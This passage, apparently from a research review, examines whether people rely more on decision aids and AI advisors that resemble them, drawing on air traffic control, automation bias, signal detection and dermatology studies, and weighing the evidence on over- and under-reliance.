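A larger gap is that all the advice in the replay experiment was workable, and the researchers told controllers it would always solve the conflict, though not always in the best way. If workable advice counts as right, conformance reduced under-reliance from 43% to 25%. Over-reliance could not occur without wrong advice, so the experiment can't show whether controllers would have caught a bad solution that resembled their own. The one-second faster response is also ambiguous, because controllers may find familiar advice easier to check or may check it less.

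To test this with the same method, an experimenter could add a third aircraft to a conflict so that the controller's earlier solution now leads straight into it, and do the same with a colleague's solution. Controllers should reject their own replayed solution more often than the colleague's if they know it well enough to see at once where it fails, and less often if familiarity makes them less careful.

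MAHALO's design guidelines show how easily similarity can be mistaken for quality. In *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) classify AI systems by conformance and transparency. They describe a conformal system as "doing the right thing" and a nonconformal one as "doing a strange thing", and conclude that transparency isn't required as long as the system does the right thing. But a controller with a mistaken plan would also think that a system sharing it was doing the right thing, and would have no explanation to reveal the mistake.

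### The case for conformance

Designers reply that advice brings no benefit if nobody accepts it. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, warned that low acceptance could lead controllers to abandon a tool and lose its potential gains in safety and performance. In CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, MAHALO coordinator Stefano Bonelli makes the same point about trust. *Solution space path planning* (2026) attributes the small number of decision-support tools in real operations to limited acceptance by controllers.

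Controllers may also not use a system until they trust it, and may not trust it until they have used it. Westin and colleagues therefore propose starting with highly conformal advice and gradually moving towards better solutions as trust grows. This would give controllers time to learn from the system, but their trust would be based on advice they could easily recognize as their own, rather than on the different advice the system would give later.

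The value of acceptance depends on what the advice adds. Advice that exactly copies what the controller would have done can save time and effort, but it can't improve the solution. Westin accepts this and expects the gains to come mainly from controllers being more willing to use the system. The argument is stronger for advice that compromises between familiar and optimal solutions. At the acceptance rates in the replay experiment, advice that controllers accept 75% of the time would match the overall benefit of advice they accept 57% of the time, even if it were only about three-quarters as useful each time they followed it.

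That calculation leaves out faulty advice. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 pieces of advice are faulty, and conformance raises acceptance of good and faulty advice alike from 56.6% to 75%. Controllers would then follow about 182 more good solutions and about two more faulty ones. This is a net gain only if the harm from following a faulty solution is less than about 99 times the benefit of following a good one. That is far from certain when the good solution saves a few miles of flying and the faulty one puts two airliners too close together. The balance improves if controllers spot faults more easily in familiar advice, and worsens if they stop looking for them.

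Westin and colleagues concede that conformal advice, which copies a controller's own solutions, will sometimes reproduce human errors. Westin also warns that personalisation can raise acceptance and trust regardless of how well a system performs. Cocchioni and colleagues advise against making full personalisation the main aim. They recommend that systems search for the best solution, adjust it to the controller's preferences where appropriate, and explain any departure from those preferences. Yet according to the 2025 survey, air traffic control researchers have not widely considered the danger that controllers will trust advice too much when it is designed to be accepted.

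Advice tailored to each controller may also suit the individual better than the team. Controllers often work in pairs and hand traffic over to one another, so each needs to understand what the other is doing and why. Training makes their methods more alike for this reason. A system that reinforced each controller's own habits could make handovers harder, even if both accepted more of its advice.

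## At equal accuracy, do people rely more on an advisor that resembles them?

Unlike the controllers in the replay experiment, participants in a study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues received both right and wrong advice. The advice came from decision aids that were equally accurate but made errors on different cases.

They first asked 305 people to answer 50 questions on one of three tasks. The tasks were to judge whether a person in a photograph was over 21, whether a criminal defendant would commit a new crime within two years, and whether someone on a speed date wanted to see their date again. Each task included some questions that most people got wrong and others that almost everyone got right. The researchers then created the aids by taking the correct answers and reversing some. The human-like aids were wrong on the questions that people most often got wrong. The reverse aids were wrong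 on the questions that people most often got right, and the random aids were wrong on questions picked by chance.

Another 596 people then answered the same questions, each with one aid. For each question, they gave an answer, saw the aid's answer and gave a final one. After each of the first 25 questions, they learned whether they and the aid had been right. They got no feedback on the other 25, but won or lost ten cents for each answer. Half of the aids were as accurate as a majority vote of the first group (60% to 76%, depending on the task), and the other half were right on 84% of the questions.

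The table shows how people responded. The rates for right and wrong advice are calculated from the study's regression.

| | Human-like aids | Random aids | Reverse aids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions with opposing advice | 26% | 44% | 57% |
| Opposing advice accepted | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| Right opposing advice accepted | 47% | 37% | 36% |
| Wrong opposing advice accepted | 34% | 21% | 12% |
| All decisions changed to match the aid | 11% | 14% | 15% |

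People were more willing to take opposing advice from the human-like aids, but the reverse aids changed more decisions overall because they contradicted people more than twice as often. Whether resemblance increases reliance therefore depends on whether one measures reliance per piece of opposing advice or across all decisions.

With task and accuracy held constant, people were about 15 percentage points more likely to accept opposing advice from a human-like aid than from a reverse one. This effect was almost as large as that of accuracy, since people were about 18 points more likely to accept such advice from the 84% accurate aids than from the considerably less accurate ones.

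People also rated the human-like aids as more useful and more predictable than the reverse aids, and estimated their accuracy to be about six percentage points higher, although the two were equally accurate. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman has suggested that people tolerate machine errors that a human might make, but not errors that seem absurd, which were the only kind the reverse aids made.

### Better judgment or easier questions?

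Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found no evidence that similarity helped people tell right advice from wrong. People accepted more of both from the human-like aids than from the reverse aids. If anything, they were more discerning with the reverse aids, accepting right advice about 23 percentage points more often than wrong advice, compared with 13 points for the human-like aids.

That advantage may exist only because the reverse aids erred on easy questions. Suppose a reverse aid classifies a man of 60 as under 21. Anyone who has looked at the photograph will reject this advice, even if they know nothing about the aid. A human-like aid is more likely to go wrong on a 19-year-old who looks 25. Most people make the same mistake, so the aid contradicts only the few who answered "under 21", and they are probably unsure and easily persuaded to change their answer. Someone who treated every aid alike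 and changed only the answers they were unsure of would therefore still reject more of the reverse aid's wrong advice.

Correct advice raises a similar problem. When a human-like aid correctly contradicts someone, that person has usually made a mistake on a question that most others got right. When a reverse aid does so, the person has usually made a common mistake, perhaps with confidence. Overall, the human-like aids tended to contradict unusual answers, while the reverse aids tended to contradict common ones. If people are less sure of their unusual answers, they would accept more opposing advice from the human-like aids even without noticing any resemblance.

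The study can't separate the effect of resemblance from the effect of confidence, because it did not record how sure people were of each answer. The statistical analysis allowed for some questions leading to more changes of mind than others, but two people who give different answers to the same question may also differ in how sure they are.

The reported rates imply that advice raised accuracy by roughly 7 percentage points with the human-like aids and 9 with the reverse aids, a difference that was only just statistically significant. If participants had always known whether to trust their own judgment or the aid's, they would have reached about 83% accuracy with the human-like aids and 98% with the reverse aids, so they fell much further short of what was possible with the reverse aids.

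People were almost three times as likely to accept wrong opposing advice from a human-like aid as from a reverse aid. Even so, such advice turned right answers into wrong ones in only about 2% of decisions with human-like aids, compared with 3% with reverse aids, because the human-like aids rarely contradicted someone who was right. Their main weakness was that they gave the same wrong answer as the participant in about 17% of decisions, compared with 2% for the reverse aids. A measure of over-reliance based on opposing advice excludes these shared errors.

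### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

A cleaner test of resemblance gives everyone the same advice on the same cases and varies only their earlier experience with the advisor. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, ran such a test with 301 people who predicted the outcomes of 30 speed dates. The first 20 were cases on which people in a pilot study had felt confident, although most of those people had been wrong on six of them.

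Each of the three models was right on 14 of these 20 cases. One gave the majority's answer every time, so it made the same six errors as most people. Another gave the majority's answer on only eight cases, because it was right on the six that most people got wrong and made its six errors on cases that most people got right. The third was in between. On the last ten cases, all three gave identical advice. Participants never learned whether they or the model had been right.

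People who had agreed with their model more often in the first 20 cases were more likely to switch to its answer in the last ten. The groups with the highest and lowest agreement differed by about half a standard deviation, and people relied least on the model that could have corrected every common error. Reliance increased both when the model was right and when it was wrong. People also thought the model that agreed with them was more accurate, more reliable and easier to understand. Everyone got the same advice on the same final cases, so the difficulty of the questions can't explain the result.

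Judging an advisor by agreement can be reasonable when there is no other information. Suppose a person's errors are independent of the model's, and the person is right on 90% of the cases they feel sure about. On those cases, they will agree 82% of the time with a model that is 90% accurate, but only 58% of the time with one that is 60% accurate, so agreement is a useful sign of accuracy. But a person who is right on only half of the cases they feel sure about will agree with both models half the time. Agreement is also less informative if the model shares the person's errors, as in the infection example.

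In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. After that, the stated accuracy clearly affected reliance, but how often participants had agreed with the model had no detectable effect. Among participants told 80%, those who had agreed with the model less often seemed to rely on it slightly more, though this could be chance. Lu and Yin suggest that people who often disagree with a model may doubt themselves when they learn how accurate it is.

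This seems to conflict with Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, whose participants took more opposing advice from human-like aids even though they had seen 25 of the aid's answers marked right or wrong. Perhaps an absurd error reduces reliance more when people see it than when an overall score hides it. Or participants may have taken more opposing advice from the human-like aids because those aids contradicted them when they were unsure, and feedback on accuracy would not change that.

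Lu and Yin's third experiment, with 402 people, varied how confident people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreement on cases people felt sure about reduced their reliance if they had mostly agreed with the model on other cases they felt sure about, but had no detectable effect if they had mostly agreed with it on cases they were unsure of. Lu and Yin warn that people who feel they lack expertise may not be alarmed enough when a model contradicts something they do know.

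### When agreement makes little difference

*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) found that agreement on difficult cases had much less effect on reliance. The researchers asked 493 people to predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested, with advice from two models that were both right about 66% of the time. On ten hard cases, they switched between the models so that the advice matched the participant's own answer nine times, five times or once. Everyone then got advice from the same model on 15 new cases.

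Earlier agreement made almost no difference to how often people's final answers matched the advice. Among people who had received no feedback, those with five matches switched to the model's answer about nine percentage points more often than those with one match. The evidence for this difference was weak overall but clearer on hard cases. Nine matches did not increase reliance further. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people may have found an advisor redundant when it nearly always agreed with them. Among people who had received feedback, agreement had no detectable effect.

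The instructions may explain part of the difference from Lu and Yin's first experiment. Participants were told that the model was well calibrated, meaning that its probability estimates match how often the predicted events happen. They therefore knew something about its quality from the start and had less need to judge it by agreement.

When people had no feedback, agreement made them more confident in their own predictions, by 0.38 points on a five-point scale with five matches compared with one. But they were right on only 45% of the hard cases, so an advisor that agreed with them on those would usually have been confirming a mistake. An advisor can therefore make people more confident in their mistakes without making them follow its advice more often.

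People also trust an advisor more when it agrees with them. In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education* (2026), Wang, Ni and colleagues had 59 trainee teachers each predict 25 students' final grades with help from an AI. Their trust in the AI's prediction averaged about 6 out of 7 when it matched their own and a little over 4 when it didn't. Predictions that matched the AI's were also more accurate, and Wang and colleagues conclude that consistency between people and AI improves performance.

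The study can't establish this because the researchers observed agreement rather than assigning it. If an AI is usually close to the truth, people who are also close to the truth will agree with it more often, even if agreement has no effect on them. Also, about half of the participants saw the AI's prediction before making their own, so some of their agreement was reliance. In that group, the average error was 0.80 points when the predictions matched and 0.99 when they didn't. In the group that answered first, the figures were 0.80 and 0.82. This difference between the groups could be due to chance, but one would expect it if agreement itself did little for accuracy.

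### Advisors that decide as their users do

A designer can also build an aid that makes decisions the way its user does. *The Impact of Behavioral Similarity on DSS Advice Acceptance* (2022) reports a field experiment in which users accepted more advice from a decision support system that behaved like them. This agrees with the results for controllers' replayed solutions, but none of these results show whether decisions improved.

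Bao, Danwitz and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration*, came closer to testing cue agreement itself. They analysed data from 587 people who chose repeatedly among ten boxes that paid out different amounts on average. On each turn, players could take the box that had paid best so far or try one they knew little about. Suppose one box has averaged 60 points over ten tries and another paid 55 on its only try. A player who considers only past payouts will choose the first, while one who gives enough weight to uncertainty will try the second, because its true average could well be higher.

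Past payouts and uncertainty act as cues, and the weight a player gives to uncertainty determines how much they explore. Participants first played without advice, and the researchers estimated this weight for each person by fitting a learning model to their choices. Most participants then got advice from an algorithm of the same type as that model, set to explore a little, a moderate amount or a lot. The rest continued without advice.

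All three versions of the algorithm improved people's choices, but people were no more willing to follow one that explored about as much as they did. They were more likely to follow one that explored less. Bao and colleagues suggest that such an algorithm changes its recommendations less often, and that people may take this consistency as a sign of expertise. TU Dresden's *New Publication in the Journal of Behavioral Decision Making* (2025) reports the same main finding for the published version, that people did not prefer advice that matched their own tendencies.

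Players in this game saw the payout after every choice, so they could judge the advice by its results. As in Lu and Yin's second experiment, resemblance may matter less when people have better evidence of how good an advisor is. Players also may not have noticed how much weight the algorithm gave to uncertainty, since they saw only which box it recommended.

### Shared values and shared reasons

Values can affect which advice people accept even when there is no agreed right answer. Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, asked people which patient should receive a kidney. Some got recommendations from an AI with ethical preferences like their own, and others from an AI with different ones. As with the human-like and reverse aids, the dissimilar AI had more effect on decisions overall, but people who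 disagreed with the AI were more likely to change their minds if its preferences were similar to theirs.

The kind of disagreement may again be part of the reason. Suppose a participant and an AI both give priority to younger patients. They will tend to disagree only when two patients have nearly equal claims, and the participant then has little reason to insist. A dissimilar AI will also disagree when one patient's claim seems much stronger to the participant. Narayanan and colleagues found that the effect came from the values displayed in the AI's recommendations, not from perceived similarity to the AI. This fits the close-call explanation but doesn't prove it.

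People don't always prefer a similar human advisor either. *The impact of information from similar or different advisors on judgment* (Gino, Shang and Croson, 2009) found in three studies that people gave more weight to a similar advisor when judging their own actions, but to a different advisor when judging other people's. It attributes this partly to how informative the advice seemed and how difficult the judgment was. A Harvard investigation later concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on this result alone.

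In the experiment with three moral advisors described earlier, Park and colleagues measured people's values with a questionnaire and used eight dilemmas that each set two values against each other. In one, the user chooses between going to a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. The party fits the values of someone who ranks caring for others above achievement. One advisor recommended going because it would show the friend that the user cared. Another recommended going because it would strengthen the user's reputation. The third recommended staying at home because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

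As noted earlier, participants most often chose to consult the third kind of advisor (40% of choices). The advisor that matched both their values and the favoured option got 31%, and the one that matched only the option got 29%. That difference could easily be due to chance, so there was no sign that people cared whether an advisor's reasons matched their own values when two advisors gave the same recommendation.

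The third advisor may have got 40% of the votes because it shared people's reasons, or only because it was the one that offered a different view. The other two advisors always recommended the same option, so they split the votes of everyone who wanted to hear it, and together they got 60%. No advisor recommended the other option for reasons based on the other value.

The preference also disappeared when people had to choose an advisor for new tasks, such as responding to an apology or screening job candidates. No advisor was clearly ahead, and compared with the earlier choices, people had shifted by about 13 percentage points from the advisor that shared only their reasons towards the one that matched both. People may like to hear a different view when they make the decision themselves, but be warier of it when they can't see what the advisor will do. The tasks also differed, so the AI's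 greater autonomy may not be the cause.

The choices were hypothetical and showed only what participants preferred, not whether they relied on advisors appropriately. The "favoured" option was also inferred from the questionnaire, and some participants might have chosen the other one.

### Cues, answers and values

These studies all concern similarity between people and their advisors, but they varied different things.

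| Study | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | Weight given to a cue (uncertainty) | Similarity did not increase compliance |
| *The Impact of Behavioral Similarity on DSS Advice Acceptance* | Whether the system behaved like its user | Acceptance rose |
| Grgić-Hlača and colleagues | Which cases the aid got wrong | More opposing advice accepted, but fewer decisions changed |
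| Lu and Yin | How often answers matched, and shared errors | Reliance rose only when accuracy was unknown |
| Fogliato and colleagues | How often answers matched | Little effect on reliance, more confidence without feedback |
| Wang and colleagues | Order of advice and decision; agreement only observed | Trust was higher when answers matched |
| Narayanan and colleagues | Values shown in recommendations | More changes of mind per disagreement, but less effect overall |
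| Park and colleagues | Recommendations and the values behind the reasons | Preferences depended on the advisor's role |
| Gino and colleagues | Similarity of a human advisor | Effect depended on whose actions people judged |

Only Bao and colleagues directly set the advisor's weight on a cue and compared it with each person's own. Lu and Yin, who varied the advisor's answers and errors, provide the clearest evidence that resemblance makes people accept wrong advice. Their result applies to cue agreement only where similar weights produce similar answers. Operators who never learn how accurate the advisor is would be most likely to accept wrong advice for this reason.

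## Does advice replace the operator's own reading of the cues?

In many of the experiments on resemblance, participants judged each case before they saw any advice. At work the advice often comes first, and the operator may then never form their own judgment. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues use the title term for errors that people make when they treat a machine's output as a substitute for actively looking for information. They had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights that allowed two kinds of error: missing an event because the machine failed to report it (omission), and following a wrong prompt although other available cues contradicted it (commission).

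Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes a simpler flight task with 80 students. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had a monitoring aid that told them when and how to respond. Of 100 events, the aid failed to report six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

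Students with the aid missed 41% of the six events it failed to report, while students without an aid missed 3%. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those who didn't. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. If people responded the same way to an aid that was wrong on more than about 20% of events, it would do more harm than good.

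The aid was meant to monitor the same gauges and map as the students and apply the same rules. Cue agreement was therefore about as high as a designer could make it, and students could spot any error with a glance at the gauges and map. As in the airliner example, shared cues can reveal an advisor's faults, but only if the operator looks at those cues. Skitka did not vary which cues the aid used, so the experiment can't show whether students would have made more or fewer errors with an aid that used different ones.

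In another experiment, 48 pairs made about as many omission and commission errors as 48 people working alone, although the second member of each pair also had arithmetic problems to do. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no detectable difference, and neither did telling people during training that they must check. Teaching people about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omissions.

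Wrong advice can also override what pilots feel through the aircraft's movements. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on aircraft icing, which calls for different responses depending on whether the ice is on the wings or the tail. Pilots with an aid that identified the icing made more correct decisions than unaided pilots when the aid was right, and fewer when it was wrong. Wrong information did more harm when the aid also recommended what to do.

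### Not looking, not seeing and not believing

An operator might follow a wrong prompt for any of these reasons:

- They don't look at the cues that contradict it.
- They look at the cues but don't take them in.
- They see the conflict and give the machine more weight.

Skitka tested whether people discount cues they have seen by giving 70 students a written emergency in which they did not have to search for information. A flight computer indicated that one engine was on fire, while the gauges indicated that the other was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story. Each version stated how often the computer and the gauges were right. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. Students mostly followed whichever source was more accurate. Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear power plant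 gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04.

Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check. However, the averages in the engine scenario hide that one group of students leaned towards the computer and another towards the gauges. Comparing two written percentages is also easier than noticing a gauge while steering.

In the car and power plant scenarios, students tended to follow the source that called for action, such as shutting down the reactor, over the one that didn't. Wrong prompts in the flight task usually called for action that the gauges didn't justify, so a preference for acting may also explain some commission errors.

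In a study by Manzey and colleagues, engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, and an aid named the cause whenever a fault occurred. To check its diagnosis, students had to click on individual readings, which stayed visible for ten seconds. The computer recorded these clicks, so the researchers could see what each student had checked. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

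Eleven of the 18 had opened all the readings they needed. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than before, while those who followed the wrong diagnosis spent no longer than usual. This suggested that many of the latter had looked without taking anything in, although the clicks could not show what they had noticed.

In a second experiment with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had responded to the aid's wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had followed the diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the readings they needed to check it, and four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Only one had seen that the readings conflicted with the diagnosis and followed it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

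Of the four who could not correctly report the readings, three remembered a normal nitrogen flow. A normal flow would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the actual flow was much lower. They may have misread it or misremembered it a moment later. Poor memory alone probably does not explain the error, because only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had similar trouble. Three people is a very small sample, but their answers suggest that advice can change what an operator believes a cue showed.

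In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey attributed complacency (monitoring a machine too little because it usually works) and most automation bias to attention. The capsule experiments support that view, but they also show that a record of what operators looked at can overstate how much they checked.

Students who had already seen the aid fail once were much less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis at the end (2 of 44, compared with 9 of 44 who had not seen a failure). In the longer sessions, an early failure also reduced students' trust, which recovered slowly as the aid gave correct diagnoses. Even as their trust recovered, these students kept opening about 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for those who had seen no failure.

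### When it makes sense not to check

Operators check less when a machine is more reliable. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier experiments and found that when a larger share of alarms were correct, people more often followed them without checking. They treated the absence of an alarm in the same way. In Schuler's own experiments, participants had to detect threats while doing a tracking task, and they accepted somewhat less accurate detection to give the tracking more attention.

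Checking takes time that the operator may need for something else, so failing to look is not always a bias. A more reliable aid can also leave fewer errors uncaught even if operators check it less. If an aid is wrong 10% of the time and operators miss 40% of its errors, 4% of cases end in an uncaught error. If an aid is wrong 2% of the time and operators miss 90% of its errors, 1.8% of cases do. The flight task was different because its gauges were never wrong and took only a glance to read.

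### How far should advice move a judgment?

An operator who reads the cues still has to combine them with the advice. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on uncertain evidence, describes how an ideal observer would do this. The theory suits Bartlett and McCarley's experiments with blue and orange dots, in which the aid was right 93% of the time.

Suppose each image gives the viewer an impression, x, on a scale from blue to orange. x averages −1 for blue images and +1 for orange images, with a standard deviation of 1 for each, and the two kinds are equally common. A viewer who answers "orange" whenever x is above zero will be right 84% of the time, about as often as the participants were without the aid.

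If the aid's answer is "orange", the odds are 93 to 7, or 13.3 to 1, that the image is orange. The viewer's own impression multiplies those odds by e²ˣ. The ideal viewer answers "orange" whenever the result is greater than 1:

13.3 × e²ˣ > 1, which means x > −1.29

The threshold therefore moves from 0 to −1.29. An impression of −1, typical of a blue image, favours blue by only 7.4 to 1, which is not enough to override the aid. When the aid answers "blue", the threshold moves to +1.29 instead.

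| Threshold after the aid answers "orange" | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the aid) | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| −0.65 (half the ideal shift) | 95% | 64% | 93% |
| −1.29 (ideal shift) | 99% | 38% | 95% |
| No threshold (always follows the aid) | 100% | 0% | 93% |

The ideal viewer follows 62% of the wrong advice, which is more than someone who shifts only halfway. Rejecting more of the wrong advice would mean also rejecting more right advice, which is far more common. A high rate of over-reliance therefore does not by itself show that people are using an aid badly. It has to be compared with the best rate given the quality of the aid and of the operator's own evidence.

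Across three experiments, Bartlett and McCarley estimated that participants' thresholds moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. With the aid, participants were right about 90% of the time, less often than if they had copied its answers. Awarding points for correct answers did not noticeably help.

Their accuracy was also lower than the 93% that the table gives for half the ideal shift. This could be because people's thresholds differed or because people looked less carefully once the aid had answered. The model leaves out the second explanation because it assumes that people see the image equally well with and without advice.

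These participants gave the aid too little weight, while students in the flight and capsule tasks seemed to give it too much. The tasks differed in how reliable the operator's own evidence was and how much effort it took to get. The dot images were always in view but hard to judge, and the aid was usually more accurate than the participants. The gauges and capsule readings could show whether the aid was right, but people had to turn their attention to them. Operators may therefore rely too much on weak evidence that is already in view, yet fail to collect strong evidence when they have to look for it.

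### Using both sources or choosing one

People may not combine the aid's advice with their own impression. Bartlett and McCarley found that their data were fitted equally well by another model, in which a person who disagrees with the aid defers to it a fixed proportion of the time, however strong their own impression is. The model fitted best when that proportion varied among people from never to always. Bartlett and McCarley thought this less plausible than a shared tendency to shift the threshold too little. An experiment could distinguish the models by including some very clear images, since people who shift a threshold would override the aid more often on those.

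Kneeland and Houpt (2021), in *Do people use all information when making decisions with an automated aid?*, had participants make quick judgments of length with an aid. Response times suggested that participants stopped after using one source, either the aid or the lengths themselves. Both sources influenced their answers over the whole experiment, so they may have switched between the two from trial to trial. Rewards for good performance and early experience of the aid failing did not change this. People with more time may combine the sources.

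Cue agreement is harder to measure when operators switch between judging cases themselves and copying the advice. Suppose a doctor judges half of the patients by temperature and copies a program's answer for the rest, and the program uses a blood test. A regression fitted to the doctor's final answers will give weight to both cues, as if the doctor considered both for every patient, even though the doctor never looks at the blood test.

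### Advice before or after the operator's own look

An ideal observer reaches the same conclusion whether the advice comes before or after the evidence, because the order in which odds are multiplied doesn't affect the result. Order matters only if early advice changes what the operator looks at, takes in or remembers.

Bartlett and McCarley showed the aid's answer before each image. They cite a 2006 study by Wiegmann, McCarley and colleagues in which people depended on an aid to a similar degree whether its answer came before or after the image. The order may matter when cues take effort to collect. In the capsule task, students who had to diagnose the problem before seeing the aid's diagnosis would have had to open and interpret the readings, as the unaided group did. The experiments did not test this.

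Asking for the operator's answer first would also have drawbacks. It would use up some of the time the aid saves, and people who have committed to an answer might be even less willing to change their minds when the aid is more accurate. It would do little to prevent omissions, because an aid that misses an event doesn't alert the operator that a judgment is needed.

An answer the operator records before seeing the advice shows whether later agreement is independent. In the infection example, a doctor and a program with independent errors agree on 68% of patients, and 94% of the agreed answers are right. Suppose the doctor instead copies the program's answer for half of the patients, chosen at random, and judges the others independently. The doctor is still right 80% of the time, but the two agree on 84% of patients, and only 86% of the agreed answers are right.

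A doctor and a program that judged every patient separately but were both wrong on 12% of them would produce the same figures. A hospital that kept only the final answers could not tell whether the doctor and the program tended to make the same mistakes or the doctor had often not examined the evidence. To find out, it would need the doctor's judgments of some patients, made without the program's advice.

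## Do clinicians rely more on AI that uses the findings they use?

The most direct clinical evidence comes from dermatology, because dermatologists can name the features that make a mole look like cancer and an AI can learn to name the same ones. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI built to distinguish melanomas from nevi (ordinary moles). It learned to find features from a fixed list, using 3,611 images in which fourteen dermatologists had marked them. It diagnosed melanoma when it detected at least two signs of melanoma, such as grey patterns or thick branching lines. The features it displayed were therefore the ones it had used to make the diagnosis, whereas many explanation methods construct an explanation after the AI has produced its answer.

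The study's 116 participants first diagnosed images on their own and selected the features that had led them to each diagnosis. They later diagnosed the images with the AI's answer, and then with both its answer and its features. Because participants had chosen their features before seeing any advice, the AI can't have suggested those features.

The researchers measured overlap with the Sørensen-Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared features divided by the combined length of the two lists. Suppose a clinician names grey patterns and thick lines, and the AI names grey patterns and black dots near the edge. They share one feature and their lists have four entries in total, so the overlap is 2 × 1 / 4 = 0.5. The average overlap between clinicians and the AI was low, at 0.27, and almost the same as the average between two clinicians looking at the same image (0.28).

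After each diagnosis, participants rated their trust in the AI's decision from 1 to 10. When their diagnosis matched the AI's, trust was slightly higher if their features overlapped more with the AI's, with a correlation of 0.087. The correlation was 0.23 when both diagnosed melanoma and −0.10 when both diagnosed a nevus. The strongest correlation corresponds to only about 5% of the variation in trust.

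Chanda and colleagues observed the overlap but didn't vary it, so something else could explain the correlation. An obvious melanoma might lead the doctor and the AI to name the same features and also make the doctor trust the AI's answer more. The phase where participants saw the AI's diagnosis without its features provides a partial check. Trust had no detectable correlation with overlap in that phase, although obvious cases should have raised trust there too. However, the check pooled melanomas and nevi, so it doesn't separately test the stronger result for melanomas.

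For nevi, the AI often gave the reason "melanoma simulator", meaning a harmless mole that looks like a melanoma. It had learned this from one dermatologist, who used the label for most nevi. Many participants disagreed with this reason. Chanda and colleagues suggest that an error no human colleague would make may have disrupted the relationship between overlap and trust, citing the experiment with human-like and reverse aids.

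Trust depended much more on whether the participant and the AI agreed on the diagnosis than on whether their features matched. It averaged 7.55 when they agreed on the diagnosis and 4.80 when they disagreed. To separate the two influences, the researchers calculated the effect of feature overlap only for matching diagnoses, so the result can't show whether shared features make a doctor more willing to accept opposing advice.

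Seeing the features did not clearly improve decisions. Accuracy in the table is the average of the rates for melanomas and nevi.

| | No AI | AI's diagnosis | Diagnosis and features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnosis raised accuracy by six percentage points, and the features added less than one point, which could be due to chance. But the features increased trust by about 18% and participants' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12%. Participants also agreed with the AI slightly more often. Agreement with its wrong diagnoses rose more than agreement overall, though the larger increase could also be due to chance.

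Training an AI to use dermatologists' features may prevent it from finding useful patterns that dermatologists don't see. Chanda and colleagues accept this limitation because doctors can check familiar features for themselves. To test whether doctors do this successfully, a study would need to give them the same diagnosis with either the features they use or different ones, for both right and wrong diagnoses.

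### Where dermatologists look

A later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), found a clearer gain in accuracy. It gave 76 dermatologists 16 images each and an improved version of the AI, which displayed only the feature it was most confident about. Accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with the explanation. The dermatologists always saw the images with the diagnosis alone first and then saw the same images with the explanation, so a second look may have contributed to the gain.

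This study recorded dermatologists' eye movements. It did not measure trust or the overlap between the features the doctors used and those the AI used. When the AI gave only a diagnosis, dermatologists averaged 14.2 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) if they agreed with it and 19.6 if they disagreed. When the AI also gave explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. The dermatologists may have disagreed with the AI on harder images, but the number of fixations was only weakly related to difficulty, which the researchers estimated from how much the dermatologists disagreed with each other.

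Looking longer at cases where the doctor and the AI disagree is reasonable, since at least one of them is wrong. But doctors then spend less time on cases where both make the same mistake. Eye movements can't show why someone kept looking, so it is unclear from the study whether agreement reassured the dermatologists or disagreement alerted them.

### Advice that matches the first diagnosis

Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave mental health professionals and psychology students patient descriptions and triage recommendations from a mock AI. Participants trusted and accepted the recommendations more when these matched their initial diagnosis. Those who claimed greater expertise were more sceptical when the AI contradicted them.

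Bashkirova and Krpan describe this as confirmation bias, but the result doesn't show that the psychologists relied on the AI badly. Accepting a recommendation that matches their own changes no decision, and agreement can be a reasonable sign of accuracy.

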